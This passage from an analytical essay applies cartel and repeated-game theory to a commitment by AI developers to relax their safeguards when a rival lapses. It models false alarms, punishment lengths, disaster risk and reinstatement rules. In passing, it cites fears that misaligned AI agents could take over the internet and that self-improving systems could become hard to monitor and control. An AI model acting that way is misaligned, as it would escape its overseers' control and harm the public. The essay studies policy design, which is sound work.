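The calculations so far assume that A learns for certain whether B has lapsed, even if it takes a few periods. Real evidence will often be weaker. Suppose A's testers get B's new model to explain how to grow a pathogen. B may have dropped its filters, or the testers may have found a trick that would also work on A's model. In the second case B has not lapsed, so if A relaxes its safeguards, it is acting on a false alarm.

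### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies this problem in a cartel. Firms that sell an identical product agree to restrict their output. Each firm knows its own output and sees the market price, which depends on total output and on random swings in demand that no firm observes. A low price may therefore mean that a firm overproduced or that demand fell. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all enter a punishment phase, in which they return to ordinary competitive output for a fixed number of periods, whatever prices do in the meantime. The restrictions then resume automatically.

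In equilibrium, a firm's extra profit from overproducing exactly balances the higher risk of setting off a price war. No firm ever cheats, so every price war results from weak demand. Each firm can work this out, so a low price gives it no reason to suspect the others. The firms still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it.

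If A's threat to relax its safeguards deters B from lapsing, every alarm is false, and A has good reason to think so each time. But if A always forgives B for that reason, B can lapse and expect to be forgiven. A therefore has to relax its safeguards after an alarm even when it is almost sure that B did nothing wrong. A could make an exception when B is cleared by an investigation that can tell a lapse from a false alarm, because B could not count on passing it after a real lapse.

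In Green and Porter's model, repeated price wars are part of a stable cartel arrangement, although economists had often read them as a sign that the cartel kept collapsing. By the same logic, a period of relaxed safeguards would not prove that the commitment had failed or that anyone had lapsed.

Green and Porter call their assumptions about industry structure quite restrictive, and AI developers meet only some of them. The industry must be stable over time, and AI development is not. Firms must also be unable to single out a suspected cheat for punishment, and a general relaxation of safeguards cannot single one out either. All firms must see the same signal so that they know when a phase begins. If A acted on private intelligence, B might not know that a phase had started or when it would end. Finally, the signal must be imperfect, which rules out industries whose transactions are few and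 publicly announced. Major model releases are public in this way, but internal research and security against theft are much harder to observe.

### The price of each extra period

Let α be the probability of an alarm in a period when both developers keep their safeguards, and β the probability when one of them lapses. Both developers see the alarm at the end of the period. They then relax their safeguards for L periods, ignoring any further alarms, before reinstating them.

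Let V be a developer's expected total at the start of a period with safeguards in place, and let D be the value it loses if a phase begins instead. In the phase it earns p for L periods and then returns to V, so

D = V − [p(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ) + δᴸV] = (1 − δᴸ)(V − p/(1 − δ)).

If nobody lapses, the developer earns c now and has a probability α of losing D in the next period. This gives V = c + δ(V − αD). Its average payoff, meaning the constant amount per period that would be worth as much as V, is (1 − δ)V = c − δαD. Substituting this into the expression for D and solving gives

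D = (1 − δᴸ)(c − p)/[(1 − δ) + δα(1 − δᴸ)].

A lapse earns t − c at once and raises the probability of a phase from α to β. The threat therefore deters a lapse if

t − c ≤ δ(β − α)D.

A larger D makes the threat stronger, but it also lowers the average payoff, because the developers lose D after every false alarm.

In the running example with δ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, a false alarm occurs in one period out of 20 and A notices four lapses out of five. Deterrence then requires D to be at least 2/(0.9 × 0.75), or about 2.96.

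| Length of phase | D | Average payoff | Share of periods relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.91 | Does not deter | – |
| 2 periods | 3.50 | 2.84 | 9% |
| 3 periods | 4.83 | 2.78 | 13% |
| 5 periods | 6.92 | 2.69 | 20% |
| 10 periods | 10.07 | 2.55 | 33% |
| Permanent | 13.79 | 2.38 | All periods after the first alarm |

The shares come from Green and Porter's formula for the fraction of time a cartel spends cooperating, which is 1/(1 + αL) in the notation used here.

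Two periods are enough to deter a lapse, as they were without noise. A third would make each false alarm more harmful to the developers and the public, without making false alarms rarer or changing B's behaviour, since B already keeps its safeguards. For a given alarm, A should therefore make the phase just long enough to deter a lapse.

Grim trigger does badly by this standard. The first false alarm ends cooperation permanently. This happens after 20 periods on average, and more likely than not within 14. As in Wolitzky's example of the two partners, greater patience makes the result worse. If δ is 0.99, the average payoff under grim trigger falls to 1.34, while two-period phases still yield 2.82.

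Noise also weakens the permanent threat, grim trigger. The lowest δ at which it deters B rises from 0.50 to 0.59. At a δ of 0.9, the most B can earn from a lapse in a single period and still be deterred falls from 21, when A observes everything, to about 12.3. For a two-period phase, this limit falls from about 6.4 to 5.4. Grim trigger still deters B over a wider range of temptations than a short phase does, but it would lower the payoffs of A and B by about 0.46 per period.

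A phase meant to be just long enough also needs a margin for error, because A won't know β exactly. If A notices only half of all lapses, the phase has to last four periods. Choosing four when two would have been enough lowers the average payoff by 0.11, while choosing two when four are needed could end B's cooperation altogether and leave both developers with a payoff of 1. On these figures, A should choose four if it thinks there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that its detection is that poor.

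### What a better signal is worth

If the phase is exactly long enough, D equals (t − c)/[δ(β − α)]. Substituting this into the average payoff gives the most that the two developers can achieve with joint relaxation after this alarm:

c − α(t − c)/(β − α).

In the example this is 3 − 0.05 × 2/0.75, or 2.87. Relaxing safeguards for two periods after every alarm yields slightly less, 2.84, because it is a little more punishment than necessary. The developers could reach 2.87 by relaxing them for one period after every alarm and using a public lottery to add a second period with a probability of about 65 per cent.

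Neither L nor δ appears in the formula. As long as some phase is long enough to deter a lapse, more patience or a cleverer choice of length cannot raise the limit. Only a smaller temptation or a better signal can. At a δ of 0.9, the quality of the signal has these effects:

| False alarms (α) | Detection (β) | Shortest phase | Average with that phase | Best attainable | Average if permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
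| 0.01 | 0.8 | 2 periods | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 2 periods | 2.84 | 2.87 | 2.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4 periods | 2.73 | 2.78 | 2.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 8 periods | 2.59 | 2.60 | 2.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 periods | 2.24 | 2.33 | 1.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | None | – | – | – |

Once A notices most lapses, it gains more by avoiding false alarms than by catching the remaining lapses. Perfect detection would raise the limit only from 2.87 to 2.89, but cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 2.97.

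In the last row, an alarm is too weakly related to a lapse for any threat of relaxation to work. With these payoffs and a δ of 0.9, even permanent relaxation deters B only if β is at least 0.11 + 2α. When α is 0.05, A must notice at least 21 per cent of lapses. Just above this limit, the phase has to be very long. If A notices 22 per cent of lapses, the phase must last 25 periods, which is close to grim trigger in practice. If more than about 44 per cent of safe periods produce an alarm, no phase length deters B, even if A never misses a lapse. A and B should then improve their monitoring before they argue about durations.

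Permanent relaxation is much easier to defend when α is close to zero. With one false alarm in 1,000 periods and β still at 0.8, grim trigger yields an average of 2.98, less than 0.02 below the average for a two-period phase. If a period is a month, the first false alarm would come after 83 years on average. A might reasonably accept such a small loss to deter B from giving in to much larger temptations. Some lapses leave evidence this clear. For example, if B publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can download and check them. A claim that B's internal security has slipped is harder to verify, so a permanent response to it would be hard to justify.

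False alarms also become more frequent as the number of developers grows. Suppose five developers have made the commitment, each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and an alarm about any of them makes all five relax. A false alarm then occurs in about 23 per cent of the periods in which all five keep their safeguards. If the payoffs stay the same, the shortest phase is four periods, the average payoff drops to 2.18, and the developers spend nearly half their time without the matched safeguards.

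### Choosing the alarm as well as the length

A can also decide how much evidence counts as an alarm. Porter's *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (discussion paper 1981, journal article 1983) models a cartel that chooses both its trigger price and the length of its price wars. He found that the firms generally do best to produce more than the quantity that would maximise their joint profit in a single period. Green and Porter explain that the firms give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. The best quantity never falls as the number of firms or the variability of demand rises, and with very many firms it reaches the ordinary competitive level.

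Developers could make a similar trade by agreeing on a slightly less demanding standard. Suppose this lowered c from 3 to 2.95 but cut the gain from a lapse from 2 to 1. The developers' best attainable average would rise only from 2.87 to 2.88, and the public would have weaker safeguards in every normal period in exchange for fewer or shorter relapses.

According to David Pearce's 1992 account, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), Porter also found that it is often optimal for the price war to last for ever. This seems to contradict the rule about short phases, but that rule takes α and β as given, while the firms in Porter's model choose them through the trigger price.

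In the formula for the best attainable average, the loss from false alarms is α(t − c)/(β − α), which equals (t − c)/(β/α − 1). For given t and c, the loss therefore depends only on β/α, which is how many times more likely an alarm is after a lapse than without one. A stricter standard of evidence usually raises this ratio, because very strong evidence seldom appears without a lapse. But A then misses more lapses, so it has to make the phase longer to keep B deterred.

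Suppose A sums up its evidence about B in a score. The scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 if B has kept its safeguards and on about 2.5 if it has lapsed, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A treats any score above a cut-off as an alarm. With a δ of 0.9, the results are:

| Cut-off | False alarms | Lapses noticed | Shortest phase | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1 in 5 periods | 95% | 3 periods | 2.344 |
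| 1.64 | 1 in 20 | 80% | 2 periods | 2.842 |
| 2.33 | 1 in 100 | 56% | 3 periods | 2.952 |
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 6 periods | 2.992 |
| 3.71 | About 1 in 9,500 | 11% | Permanent | 2.998 |

The best combination in this example is a permanent response to evidence so strong that it almost never misleads. But most of the gain comes from moving from two-period to six-period phases with the stricter cut-off, which adds 0.15 to the average payoff. Permanent relaxation adds only another 0.006. It also leaves eight out of nine lapses unanswered, so it depends on B knowing the odds and correctly weighing a small risk of a very large loss. A also could not check a false-alarm rate of 1 in 9,500, because the industry has existed for far fewer weeks than that.

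OpenAI's promise to "rigorously confirm" a rival's lapse looks better once false alarms are considered than it did when A's only problem was delay. If the promise moved A from the second row of the table to the third, it would be worthwhile even though the phase would have to last one period longer. A developer that demands strong evidence should therefore be prepared to respond for somewhat longer, even if there is no delay.

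Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, dropped the restriction to a trigger price and a fixed length. They found that in the best equilibria where all firms behave alike, the firms need only two levels of output and two sets of prices. The firms produce the cooperative quantity as long as the price stays in the first set. When it leaves that set, they switch to the other quantity and keep producing it as long as the price stays in the second set. The length of the punishment therefore depends on the prices the firms observe during it.

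After each period, this plan either restarts the best equilibrium or begins the worst one. A milder punishment would deter cheating only if a wider range of prices triggered it, and Pearce explains that a wider range distinguishes good behaviour from bad less reliably. For A and B, who can only keep or relax their safeguards, the worst equilibrium is permanent joint relaxation, the case in the last row of the table.

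The punishment does not have to be permanent if the developers have a harsher action available. At a δ of 0.9, five periods of the stick described earlier, which gives each developer a payoff of −2 per period, hurts a developer about as much as permanent relaxation does. Both developers would be willing to carry it out, and they would restore their safeguards in the sixth period. The case for permanence under noise therefore rests partly on the need for a severe punishment, and A and B would need permanence only because relaxing safeguards is a fairly mild punishment in each period.

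### Making false alarms impossible

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, describe a case in which noise limits what partners can earn in any equilibrium, whatever form the punishment takes. Two partners each choose how much effort to put into a project. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, and they see only whether it succeeds. When the effort-cost parameter is 2.8, each partner would earn about 0.36 per period if both chose the most efficient equal effort, and about 0.27 if they did not cooperate. If they discount the future at all, no equilibrium gives them more than 0.30 on average, however patient they are.

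The partners can reach 0.30 with grim trigger. Each works hard enough to make success certain, and after the first failure both return permanently to the low effort of the one-period game. An honest pair never fails, so α is zero and the permanent threat does not reduce their payoffs. But working harder than is efficient lowers their payoffs in normal times.

Developers could do something similar by keeping their safeguards well above the level that would set off an alarm. If the alarm is a test in which a model must refuse 90 per cent of dangerous requests, a developer that aims for 99 per cent will rarely fail by accident. This lowers c, because the extra safeguards cost money, but the public gets better protection instead of occasional periods without any. It doesn't work for every alarm, because extra security can't prevent a false rumour that a developer has none.

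### When the alarm identifies the culprit

Radner and colleagues also explain what causes the unavoidable loss. A player whose conduct others can't observe properly must be rewarded after good outcomes as well as punished after bad ones. If only one player is hard to observe, the other can give up some of its earnings to provide the reward. If neither can observe the other, both need rewards at the same time, which is possible only if their joint earnings fall below the efficient level at other times.

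An alarm that identifies the suspected developer avoids part of this problem, because the punishment can then transfer earnings to the other developer instead of destroying them. A and B earn a combined 6 per period when both keep their safeguards, 2 when both relax them, and 5 under penance, in which only the suspect keeps its safeguards.

Suppose each developer has its own alarm, again with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, and both developers ignore the rare periods in which both alarms go off. At a δ of 0.9, one period of penance is slightly too short to deter a lapse, but two are enough. Each developer's average payoff is then 2.93, above the 2.87 maximum under joint relaxation, even though two alarms can now go wrong. The public gains less from the change, because one developer is without its safeguards in about 16 per cent of periods, whereas both are without them in 9 per cent under two-period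 joint relaxation.

Penance gives A a motive to accuse B falsely, so the scheme depends on an alarm that A cannot influence. Under joint relaxation, A has no such motive, because a false alarm hurts A as much as it hurts B.

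## Irreversible harm and races that end

In the calculations so far, a false alarm does limited harm. The developers lose some earnings, and the public has less protection until the safeguards return. But a model that A releases without filters during the phase could help somebody start an epidemic, and reinstating the safeguards would not reverse that. The calculations also assume that the race continues as before after the phase, but the race may end before the phase does.

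### How the risk builds up

Let h be the chance of a disaster in a period in which both developers have relaxed their safeguards. If h is the same in every such period and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a phase of length L is

1 − (1 − h)ᴸ.

| Length of phase | h = 0.1% | h = 1% | h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 20 periods | 2% | 18% | 64% |
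| 100 periods | 10% | 63% | 99% |

If h is 1 per cent, permanent relaxation makes a disaster more than 95 per cent likely within 300 periods, which is just under six years if a period is a week and 300 years if it is a year.

False alarms widen the difference between the two responses. Suppose nobody ever lapses, but 5 per cent of periods with safeguards in place produce a false alarm, and h is 1 per cent. Over 100 periods, the probability of a disaster is about 9 per cent with two-period phases and about 54 per cent under grim trigger.

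A constant h is a simplification. Amodei rejects the idea of a "fixed, random probability of disaster" from AI, because the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems. Here h would depend on which safeguards they dropped, and it would change as models improved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the potential damage would keep growing after that. If h rose from 1 to 3 per cent, the risk in a two-period phase would rise from about 2 to about 6 per cent. A phase length that seems tolerable when a developer announces it may therefore be too dangerous by the time a rival lapses.

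### When the threat is too dangerous to carry out

A disaster could also ruin the developers. Suppose B has lapsed and stays relaxed. By relaxing too, A earns p − s more in that period. Let X be the value A would lose in a disaster. If joining the relaxation raises the chance of a disaster by more than

(p − s)/X,

A does better to keep its safeguards and not carry out its threat. In the running example p − s is 1, so if X is 100 the limit is one percentage point. This limit applies to the risk A adds and excludes the risk B has already created.

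An X of 100 is roughly equal to everything a very patient developer would still earn in a permanently relaxed race, which is worth 99 at a δ of 0.99. At a δ of 0.9, those earnings are worth only 9, and a developer that cared about nothing else would accept up to 11 percentage points of extra risk. If its leaders also care about their own lives or other people's, X is larger and the limit is lower.

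The same danger makes B more afraid of a joint relaxation. Suppose each relaxed developer adds an equal amount of risk per period, and a disaster costs A and B 100 each. Subtracting the expected loss from the usual payoffs gives:

| Risk that each relaxed developer adds | B's payoff if it lapses alone | A's payoff if it keeps its safeguards after B's lapse | Each one's payoff if both relax | Permanent threat deters B from |
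|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 1 | δ = 0.50 |
| 0.5 points | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0 | δ = 0.33 |
| 0.9 points | 4.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | δ = 0.22 |
| 1.5 points | 3.5 | −1.5 | −2 | Not credible |
| 2.5 points | 2.5 | −2.5 | −4 | Not needed |

Shared danger strengthens the threat up to one percentage point of added risk per relaxed developer, and it shortens the phase of joint relaxation that A needs to deter B. At a δ of 0.9, A needs two periods if relaxation adds no risk, but only one once each relaxed developer adds about 0.07 points. Above two points, B has no reason to lapse because it earns more by keeping its safeguards.

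The problem arises between one and two points, where B gains from lapsing alone and A loses by following. B can then relax permanently and expect A to tolerate it. Grim trigger and a fixed phase of relaxation that ends regardless of what anyone does both fail here, because neither developer would stay relaxed while the other did.

A conditional phase could still work. Suppose each developer that relaxes adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and both must relax for one period before they return to joint safeguards. If either refuses, the phase starts again. By refusing, A would gain 0.5 now and lose 5 in the next period, so it would take part at any δ above 0.1. The threat is credible because taking part leads back to joint safeguards, whereas a permanent response offers no such return. But A would accept a 3 per cent chance of disaster in that period only to complete a punishment,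 and both developers would be better off if they agreed to skip it.

These results depend on what each developer believes. If B thinks the danger is imaginary, the possibility of a disaster won't deter it. If A has warned the public for years about catastrophic risks, B may doubt that A would add to them. OpenAI's clause avoids the second problem by allowing relaxation only where it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would probably be willing to carry out such a relaxation, but any added danger would do little to deter a rival.

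With three or more developers, shared danger can limit punishment further, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's example of players with identical payoffs. For such players, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) uses a higher floor on equilibrium payoffs, Quan Wen's effective minmax. Competing developers would come close to this case only if the fear of disaster outweighed everything else.

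### A race that could end in any period

Let q be the chance that the race continues for another period. If B values next period's earnings at 95 per cent of this period's, δ is 0.95q. Grim trigger then deters B if q is at least 0.53, and a two-period phase deters B if q is at least 0.65. These minimums correspond to expected race lengths of about 2.1 and 2.9 periods, counting the current one. With these payoffs, a time-limited response can deter B even in a fairly short race if nobody knows when the race will end.

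But the phase may not finish before the race does. Once a phase has begun, the chance that the race lasts long enough for the safeguards to return is q to the power L:

| Chance that the race continues (q) | 2-period phase | 5-period phase | 10-period phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

A phase that outlasts the race is the same as grim trigger, even if the published commitment includes an end date. Amodei argues in his September essay that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. If only two years remain, an eight-month phase takes up a third of that time and a two-year phase takes up all of it. A two-month phase would leave safeguards in place for most of the two years, but it requires a rival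 that responds within a month.

A few weeks might also matter in an AI race. A race could end when AI systems start to build their own successors, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) mentions fears that such systems could become difficult to monitor and control. Amodei said that Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next could grow over time. If two weeks matter, a relaxation of several months could cover the most dangerous part of the race.

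The chance that the race continues may also fall over time. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which δ falls gradually towards one half but never reaches it. Two players earn 2 each by cooperating and 0 each by defecting, while a lone defector earns x and its partner loses 3. Very patient players can sustain cooperation if x is 4, but if x is 5 they can't cooperate in any period, even though the game has no last period.

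The difference comes from the minimum δ at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation. When x is 4, that minimum is 0.5, and δ is always high enough. When x is 5, it rises to 0.6, and δ eventually falls below it. Cooperation must end by then, so the threat of ending it no longer deters defection in the period before. Cooperation therefore fails in that period too, and so on back to the start.

For A and B, the threshold for grim trigger is also 0.5, but a two-period phase requires 0.618. If δ declined in the same way, a permanent threat would keep working, while a commitment to two-period phases would unravel from the date when they became too short. A could lengthen the phase as δ fell, but late in the race the phase would then be almost identical to permanent relaxation.

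If the chance of continuing falls to zero, players with only two choices can't cooperate at all in this kind of game. Benoît and Krishna report that Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) found an exception for players who can vary their actions continuously. Some cooperation may then survive if the chance falls slowly enough, because players can agree on small restraints that they would gain little by breaking. For developers, this would mean agreeing on safeguards only slightly stronger than those each would choose alone.

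### A race with a known last round

As shown at the start, joint safeguards unravel when everyone knows which round will be the last, however long the phase is. Ariel Rubinstein argued in 1991 that players generally perceive even short games of known length as infinite, which would make this result irrelevant in practice. Benoît and Krishna find it curious that otherwise rational players would see twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma that way. They add that the infinite model gives little reason to expect people to defect late in the game, as they typically do in experiments.

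The argument from the last round depends on each player having only one equilibrium payoff in the stage game. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, players in a long enough finite game can come close to any feasible average payoff that gives each at least its minmax payoff. The main condition is that every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. Players can then use the last few rounds to reward or punish earlier play, and because they play a stage-game equilibrium in each of those rounds, nobody gains by deviating, even in the final one. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that one player with two equilibrium payoffs can be enough, if the players can use threats against that player to create different payoffs for the others.

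The running example does not qualify as it stands, because joint relaxation is its only equilibrium. It qualifies if each relaxed developer adds 1.5 points of risk. Then either developer can relax and earn 3.5 while the other keeps its safeguards and earns −1.5, and neither gains by changing its choice.

A and B could therefore plan to keep their safeguards until the last two rounds and then take turns relaxing them, each earning 2 over those rounds. If B lapsed earlier, A would relax its safeguards in both of those rounds, leaving B with −3. Ignoring discounting, B would gain 0.5 from the lapse and lose 5 over the last two rounds.

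In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (1993), Benoît and Krishna warn that players might agree to abandon such punishments when the time comes. Here A would refuse, because it earns 7 from the punishment instead of 2. The objection to this plan is that one developer has no safeguards in each of the final two rounds, when the models are probably at their most capable.

If relaxation poses less danger to the developers, they need an incentive from outside the game. Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper proposes a joint bank account that players pay into at the start and divide at the end. In their example, each player's share has grown to 4 by then, and a player who cheated gets nothing. Cheating in the last round gains only 3, so both players cooperate to the end. A and B would each need a final share worth more than 2.

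The account only has to prevent a lapse near the end. In a long game the players can deter earlier lapses by threatening to stop cooperating, so one modest account can protect many rounds. A bonus paid by someone else would work the same way, and Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give to retiring employees may serve this purpose. Developers would have to agree in advance on who decides whether anyone has lapsed. They would also have to believe that the money will still matter after the race, which is doubtful if winning brings enormous wealth.

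A short race can still have many rounds if the players can respond quickly. Benoît and Krishna also consider what happens in a game lasting exactly one year as the players can respond more often. A player then gains less from each lapse before the other side reacts, so the final reward can be smaller. If B gains 2 from being relaxed alone for a year, it gains about 0.17 in a month. With monthly responses, a final share slightly above 0.17 would deter a lapse in the last month.

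### Grim trigger over three rounds

Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, reaches a more hopeful result for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma by changing what counts as an equilibrium. In a simple Nash equilibrium, each player chooses one rule of behaviour, possibly with an element of chance, and has to apply it at every decision. Here the choice is the probability of following grim trigger, which must be the same in every round. The players do not discount the future. In the notation used here, grim trigger is an equilibrium over H rounds if and only if

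(H − 1)(c − p) ≥ 2(t − c).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, three rounds are enough. Suppose B departs from the rule with a very small probability in each round. Its first departure is then about equally likely to fall in any of the H rounds, so on average (H − 1)/2 rounds of punishment follow it. Each lowers B's payoff by 2. With three or more rounds, the average loss is therefore at least 2, which cancels the gain of 2 from the lapse. In a three-round race, a two-period punishment phase is identical to grim trigger, so the result applies to both. If the payoff from a lapse were 21 instead of 5, the race would need at least 19 rounds.

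This result excludes following the rule until the last round and then lapsing, the plan that causes the trouble in the standard theory. A player can't lower its probability of cooperating at the end without also lowering it at the beginning. Seven notes that this is consistent with people's cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It may also describe a company whose staff apply a published policy without asking how many rounds are left. But a developer can amend its policy shortly before the end, and a large final prize gives it a strong reason to do so. So the result is better evidence about habits than about what a determined developer would do in the last round.

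### When the prize is unusually large

The value of a lapse can also change from one period to the next. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, study a cartel whose demand rises and falls. All the firms see current demand before they set their prices, but they can't use it to predict later demand. In their basic model, a firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, so it gains most when demand is high. Its later losses depend on average future demand, which is the same in a boom as in a slump. Cooperation is therefore hardest when the immediate gain from undercutting is large.

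The firms respond by lowering their price in booms until cheating is no longer profitable. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) cites as evidence American railroads in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s and the behaviour of cement prices. An earlier version of the paper acknowledges that many economists believed price wars occur in recessions instead.

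For A and B, a boom could be a valuable discovery, which calls for a longer phase than ordinary times do. At a δ of 0.9, with an h of 1 per cent and the harm falling on the public rather than on the developers, the figures are:

| Value of a lapse (t) | Shortest phase that deters | Risk of disaster in that phase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 periods | 2% |
| 8 | 4 periods | 4% |
| 12 | 7 periods | 7% |
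| 17 | 15 periods | 14% |
| 20 | 28 periods | 25% |

No fixed length suits all these cases. Always threatening 28 periods means that an ordinary false alarm exposes the public to a 25 per cent risk of disaster, while always threatening two deters only the smallest lapse in the table. A could publish a schedule that ties the length of the phase to the size of the prize, provided that both developers can observe the prize as firms observe demand in the model. Even a schedule stops working near the end of a race. If exactly ten periods remain after the lapse, and safeguards would otherwise be certain to last through all of them, no response can deter a lapse worth more than about 14.7.

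The equivalent of lowering the price in a boom would be for A and B to agree on weaker safeguards whenever a discovery made lapsing attractive. This would reduce the gain from a lapse, but those discoveries may produce the most dangerous models.

Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can only cooperate fully or compete fully. These firms stop cooperating when demand is too high and resume when it falls. If A and B similarly suspended their joint safeguards in one period out of ten, the safeguards would be worth less to them in the future, and the largest lapse that a permanent threat could deter in the other nine periods would fall from 21 to 19.2.

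Ivaldi and colleagues found that steady growth, unlike a temporary boom, makes cheating in cartels easier to deter. In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington allow firms' expectations of future demand to change over the cycle. They find that the gain from cheating is largest in booms, but that collusion is hardest in recessions, when firms have less future profit to lose. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* likewise concludes that prices may rise in booms if fast growth tends to continue, and interprets Rotemberg and Saloner's result as one about temporary shocks. The danger is greatest when a very large prize is available and little of the race remains after it.

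### A lapse that ends the race

B might also win the race outright by lapsing. The persistent leads considered earlier made A's response less effective, but a decisive lead would prevent A from responding at all. Seven analyses this possibility in what he calls the Maas game, in which two players share a resource. Each receives a regular payoff as long as both preserve the resource, and the game ends if either liquidates it. If one player liquidates alone, it receives five times the current value of a prize and the other player receives just that value. If both liquidate together, each receives twice the value.

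If the prize and the regular payoffs grow in certain ways, both players liquidate immediately in every Nash equilibrium, even if the game could otherwise continue for ever. This happens, for example, when the discount factor δ is 0.9, the regular payoffs are 3, and the prize starts at 1 and grows by 5 per cent per period. Preserving the resource for ever would give each player 30, but each takes 2 in the first period instead. They do this because the prize would eventually grow so large that one of them would be sure to take it, and each wants to act just before the other.

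If a single lapse can decide the race, neither a permanent nor a time-limited relaxation can deter it, because the other side has no later period in which to respond. Developers or regulators would have to prevent a single lapse from being decisive, for example by enforcing a waiting period before any new model could help build its successor.

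## Making reinstatement happen on time

A two-period punishment phase does limited damage only if both developers restore their safeguards on schedule, which was an assumption behind the calculations so far. In practice, each has to decide to restore them, and neither wants to be the only one that does.

### Why both might stay relaxed

Suppose the return date has come, δ is 0.9, and any failure to return leaves both developers relaxed for ever afterwards. Counting from that date, their totals are as follows, with A's first:

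| | B restores | B stays relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| A restores | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| A stays relaxed | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

If A expects B to restore its safeguards, A gets 30 by doing the same and 14 by staying relaxed. If A expects B to stay relaxed, A gets 9 by restoring and 10 by staying relaxed. Both restoring and both staying relaxed are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. A should restore its safeguards if it thinks B is at least 6 per cent likely to do the same. If δ is 0.6, that threshold rises to an even chance.

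Giving the developers a second chance makes each less eager to restore its safeguards on time. Suppose a missed return date only leads to another two-period phase, after which both are certain to restore their safeguards. A then loses less by missing the date, so at a δ of 0.9 it restores on time only if it thinks B is at least 41 per cent likely to do so. If lateness has no consequences, each developer does best by restoring one period after the other does, for a payoff of 32 instead of 30. A commitment with a return date therefore has to treat lateness as a new lapse.

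By the return date, A may also have come to depend on the lower standard. Customers may have built products on its unfiltered model, and the staff who ran the old tests may have moved to other teams. Nobody has measured these costs. As an illustration, let restoring safeguards cost A 2 for every period it has spent relaxed, and assume again that a failed return is permanent:

| Length of phase | Cost to A of restoring | Chance of B's return that A needs to see |
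|---|---|---|
| Any, if restoring costs nothing | 0 | 6% |
| 2 periods | 4 | 29% |
| 5 periods | 10 | 65% |
| 8 periods | 16 | 100% |

After more than eight periods, A would stay relaxed even if it were certain that B would return. A developer that announces a long relaxed phase to deter a strongly tempted rival may therefore be announcing a permanent one without knowing it.

### Three rules for ending the phase

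Suppose B lapses in period 0 and A responds from period 1. With a fixed date, A announces beforehand that any phase will last two periods, so both developers are due to restore their safeguards in period 3. Nobody has to judge B's conduct in the meantime, and B loses 3.4 for a gain of 2. But B has no reason to improve early, because the date stays the same whatever B does.

A fixed date fails if B is still relaxed in period 3. A then restores its safeguards alone, earns 0, and has to begin another phase. If B repeated this every time, it would average about 2.5 per period, which is less than the 3 it could earn by keeping its safeguards. But A would average only 0.6, and would do better to stay relaxed and earn 1. So A needs the option of staying relaxed if B lapses every time A's safeguards return.

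A could instead promise to restore its safeguards once B has restored its own, which lets B control how long the phase lasts. If A restores one period after B, B does best to restore in period 1, which amounts to one period of penance. Both have their safeguards back in period 2, and B loses 2.7, which is enough to deter the lapse. But if A restores in the same period as B, B earns 5 in period 0 and 3 in every later period, so it keeps its whole gain of 2 and is not deterred.

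B therefore has to go first. A again has a motive to find fault, because it earns an extra 2 each period it can claim that B's new filters are not yet comparable. If B foresees this, it may never start.

Under the third rule, safeguards return in period 3 unless a named body votes in period 2 to extend the phase, say by another two periods. B now has a reason to improve before the vote. Restoring its safeguards one period early leaves B worse off by about 0.8, and an extension would leave it worse off by about 2.8, so B gains from restoring them early if this lowers the chance of an extension by at least 29 percentage points.

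Whether safeguards return on time depends heavily on whether the votes are needed to extend the relaxation or to end it. Suppose the body has five members, a decision takes four votes, and the evidence is so unclear that each member is equally likely to vote either way. The relaxation then continues in 19 per cent of cases if four votes are needed to extend it, and in 81 per cent if four votes are needed to end it. Even when safeguards return by default, that default fails if the body extends too readily. If it grants four out of every five possible extensions, each lasting two periods, a two-period relaxation lasts ten periods on average.

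### Trade retaliation and import duties

Governments have used all three rules, mostly in trade, where one country's temporary response to another can easily become permanent:

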